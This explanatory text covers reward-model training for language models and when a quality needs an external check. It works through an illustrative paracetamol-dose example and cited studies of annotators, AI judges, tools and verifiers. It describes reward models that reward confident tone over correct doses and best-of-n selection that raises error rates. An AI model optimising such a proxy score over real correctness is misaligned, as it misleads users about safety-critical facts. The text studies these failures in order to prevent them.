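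Ma and colleagues used their correctness model and a second model that judged usefulness to train a language model on questions people had typed into a search engine. They report that correctness improved by up to 30% and usefulness by up to 35%. The usefulness model matters because a language model can avoid errors by saying very little, as FAITH's one-word biographies show.

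## How to tell whether a quality needs an external check

External checks cost money and are sometimes wrong, so a developer needs to know which qualities require one. The developer can use the tests below to decide this for one quality at a time.

| Question | What to measure | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quality vary independently of length and tone? | How many pairs have a better answer that is shorter or less confident | Votes can't isolate the quality, so the developer needs new pairs |
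| Can annotators recognise it? | How often they match gold labels, seeing only what voters see | Votes mostly record something else |
| What would help them? | The same, after adding time, expertise or a reference separately | The evidence may not exist yet, or people may hold different standards |
| Does the reward model respond to it? | The change in score when only this quality changes | The model didn't learn it, even if the votes contained it |
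| Does accuracy survive selection? | Gold labels for the highest-scoring of many answers | The score isn't safe to train on without a check |
| Is a ranking enough? | Whether the better of two bad answers would be acceptable | The developer needs a threshold, which comparisons don't supply |

Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day for back pain. Answer A says, rather hesitantly, that the limit is 4 grams in 24 hours, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain continues. Answer B states flatly that 6 grams is fine and doesn't mention a doctor. The usual adult limit is 4 grams, and taking more can damage the liver. Of 100 annotators, 60 choose A. (All the figures about annotators, models and scores in this example are illustrative.)

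### Separating the dose from the tone

Let the right dose add d to an answer's Bradley-Terry score, a confident tone add t and the advice add a. The vote tells us only that

d − t + a = log(60/40) ≈ 0.4

Perhaps annotators couldn't judge the dose (d = 0), slightly liked a confident tone (t = 0.4) and strongly liked the advice (a = 0.8). Or perhaps they ignored the advice (a = 0) and cared about the dose (d = 0.8). To tell which, the developer can write an answer for each of the eight combinations of dose, tone and advice, and collect votes on the four pairs that differ only in dose. The answer with the right dose would win 69% of those votes if d is 0.8, and 50% if it is 0.

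It is easy to misjudge whether a quality needs an external check. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers to health questions. The answers varied in accuracy, tone and whether they had a disclaimer, but did not cover every combination. Six of the ten accurate answers had a disclaimer, compared with one of the five inaccurate ones. Someone who trusted only the answers with disclaimers would have been right about ten of the 15 without knowing any medicine.

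The rejected answers also need to include subtle errors. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the pairs may not teach subtle truthfulness. For example, a reward model trained on pairs where the correct dose is 4 grams and the wrong one is 60 grams could learn to reject absurd doses but still accept 6 grams.

### Asking annotators about the dose

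The developer then shows annotators the pairs that differ only in dose, under ordinary voting conditions, and compares their choices with the limit in the medicine's leaflet. It helps to ask annotators both which answer they prefer and which dose is right. If they know the right dose but don't vote for it, they need different instructions rather than a reference.

Most people would probably be bad at judging whether the dose is right. Depending on the answer, between 11% and 36% of Denecke and Gabarron's participants agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. One of those answers claimed that heartburn is never dangerous, which people might doubt from common sense, but they would have no such reason to doubt a wrong number of grams. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues,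 2024), four physicians supplied the reference labels for accuracy. Lay participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The two kinds were similar in length, so length doesn't explain the ratings.

Agreement between annotators cannot replace gold labels. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT with a hospital team's answers to 70 real medication questions. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but much less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.486). One of them, a specialist with 23 years' experience, found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, while the two junior physicians found them in 32 and 23. All three could nearly always tell which answer came from ChatGPT, which may have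 helped them agree on which was better.

*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that its annotators matched a more experienced team's labels 91% of the time on average, and that all three annotators agreed on 81% of items. But the experienced team may make some of the same mistakes as the annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that shared errors limit every test that relies on human annotations, which is a good reason to take the gold label for a dose from the leaflet.

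### Finding out which help works

If annotators fail, the developer gives them one kind of help at a time. In the illustrative results below, a panel of physicians supplies the gold labels for advice.

| Annotators | Choose the right dose | Choose the suitable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, one minute | 51% | 55% |
| Lay people, ten minutes | 54% | 60% |
| Lay people, one minute, with the leaflet | 96% | 62% |
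| Pharmacists, one minute | 91% | 85% |

Extra time hardly matters. The leaflet solves the problem of the dose and costs less than a pharmacist, but judging the advice takes expertise.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) also found that giving AI judges a reference mattered more than using a better judge. Three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, had to spot claims that a source text didn't support, and the experiment varied only what each judge saw. The highest score without the source was 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, and the lowest score with it was 0.775.

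The reference has to suit the task, though. A known answer helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, giving judges the source article improved their precision, but adding a correct summary undid 82% of that improvement, probably because judges treated legitimate differences between summaries as errors. The leaflet's limit is therefore a good reference for the dose, but a model answer would be a poor one for the advice, which can take several acceptable forms.

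*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with their existing knowledge. The researchers created this conflict by swapping in different answers, but it could also arise when a recommended dose changes.

### What search and code tools add

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges tools for checking answers. Their system first uses a language model to assess whether any tool suits the answers. It then searches the web for evidence, runs code or checks the mathematics, and uses the results to compare the answers. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary judge. The table shows how often GPT-4o judges matched the gold labels.

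| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems | Simple | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | Detailed | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The detailed prompt tells the judge, among other things, to write its own answer first. A developer who tried only the simple prompt would credit the tools with an 18-point gain on factual answers, although a better prompt alone brings 15 of those points. It makes sense to try such cheap changes before building a verifier. (Non-expert people matched the gold labels on the same factual pairs 76.8% of the time when they didn't call a tie.)

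Running the code made the clearest difference, because the judges without tools mostly preferred the wrong program. But tools didn't always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version that used tools. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools cut accuracy by up to 9 points.

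On general chat and safety questions, the system used no tool in 73.9% of cases and lost at most about 2 points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 failures on these questions and found the system had picked an unsuitable tool in nine. Sometimes it fact-checked the answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. Giving GPT-4o search and code without the surrounding steps didn't help noticeably. Newer models probably use tools better, so a developer should repeat the comparison rather than rely on these numbers.

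### From the votes to the selected answers

Even if annotators can judge the dose, the reward model may not have learned to. The developer can use it to score the eight versions of the paracetamol answer, then compare how much the score changes when the dose is corrected and when the tone is changed. Tone and format can easily affect the score more than the dose does. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model that was right on 87.2% of RM-Bench pairs when style favoured the right answer, and on 44.9% when style favoured the wrong one. If annotators clearly favoured the right dose but the reward model doesn't, it is worth trying more training pairs that differ only in dose before paying for a verifier.

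A reward model whose scores don't depend on the dose can still increase dosing errors. Suppose the language model gets the dose wrong in 8% of its confident answers and 2% of its tentative ones, and writes both kinds equally often, so 5% of its answers are wrong overall. If the reward model scores confident answers higher, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will almost always be a confident one, and the error rate will rise to about 8%. Matched pairs would show only that the dose has no effect on the score. To detect the rise, the developer has to check the selected answers against the leaflet.

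Counting failures matters because averages can hide them. In Rho and Lee's experiment, average quality improved while the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled.

The developer should repeat the check as the language model changes, because scores fitted to an early model's answers may not suit a later model's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that fitted scores can depend on which answers people compared.

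### When the better answer isn't good enough

A quality needs an external check when an answer has to meet a threshold, because a preference only ranks one answer against another. If two answers recommend unsafe doses, one of 6 grams and one of 8, annotators are right to prefer 6, but the user shouldn't see either. For tone, a ranking is enough because a slightly stiff answer does little harm.

A cut-off on the reward score can act as a threshold, but it has to rise with the number of answers. Suppose all the answers to a hard question are unacceptable, and 10% of them score above the cut-off by luck. The chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Rho and Lee's method brings this back to 10% by choosing a higher cut-off c such that

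(share of answers scoring below c)¹⁶ = 0.9

Only the top 0.7% of answers would then pass. This corrects for luck, but not for a reward model that consistently gives high scores to answers recommending 6 grams. Those answers could pass any cut-off, so the dose still needs a check against the leaflet.

### Deciding which answers to check

Comparing a number with a leaflet is quick enough to do every time, but a physician's review isn't. Xu, Lu and colleagues studied a similar choice between a fast preference model and a slower AI judge. They measured how unfamiliar each pair was to the preference model and sent the least familiar pairs to the judge. Sending 9.2% of pairs raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending the same number at random raised it only to 87.5%. Sending 42.5% raised it to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% from sending every pair. They didn't send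 pairs just because the predicted vote was close, since a better judge can't remove a real division in people's preferences.

Looking for unfamiliar answers won't catch a mistake that most annotators share. If they often voted for confident wrong doses, another one will look familiar. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that accepts answers scoring above one threshold, rejects those scoring below another and sends the rest for a reliable check. As a safeguard, it also checks some accepted and rejected answers at random. If 2% of accepted answers had the wrong dose, a random audit of 150 accepted answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

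More checking isn't always better. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents solved 76.6% of their tasks when a verifier checked only the closing phase, which was 4% of steps, and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step. *BudgetVerify* (2026) suggests that always using the strongest check on financial questions can change correct answers. On school mathematics, *RouteAudit* (2026) found that a single verifier matched the full set in three of four settings, and that learned rules for choosing among verifiers brought no reliable gain.

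A check that lacks the relevant reference can make answers worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak had a language model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the user's instructions. The share of instructions the model met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%.

### Reading the results together

Suppose the leaflet gives 4 grams, but 85% of annotators choose a confident answer with 6 over a hesitant one with 4. Their agreement suggests that they share a misleading cue, probably the tone. More votes won't correct the error, and neither will a panel of AI judges that follow the same cue. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus among different models works because they make different errors. If the annotators switch to 4 grams once they see the leaflet, they were missing information, and a reference or verifier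 can supply it.

Suppose annotators still disagree after reading the leaflet, this time about the advice. One thinks anyone with back pain should hear about seeing a doctor, and another finds this patronising after a single day of pain. They may hold different standards, or they may have read carelessly. The direction of their disagreements helps to distinguish the two. In *BAIT* (2026), which studied bias in news articles, one annotator marked a certain kind of bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. The paper attributes this to a difference in threshold, since careless errors would be more scattered. Asking the same people again after a few weeks also helps, because they should repeat judgments based on a standard but not careless mistakes.

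Differences in taste and interpretation seem to be common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* examined why annotators disagreed in two datasets. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disagreements examined in one and 44% in the other, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. A fact-checker would not have resolved most of these disagreements. The gap between reward model scores was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even though the models were trained on this data, so a large gap is no evidence of a shared standard. Findeis and colleagues mainly tested pairs on which experts agree, because it is less clear what a judge should aim for when they don't.

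For the paracetamol answers, users' votes are enough to judge the tone, and the leaflet is enough to check the dose for an ordinary adult. For someone with liver disease, an expert also needs to judge the dose. Physicians can say which symptoms call for a doctor, but the developer has to decide how cautious the chatbot should be before anyone can check whether an answer meets that standard. To find out whether the advice gets people to a doctor when they need one, someone has to track what they do later. Denecke and Gabarron's participants only reported whether they would seek a second opinion, and some people who say they will seek one never make the appointment.
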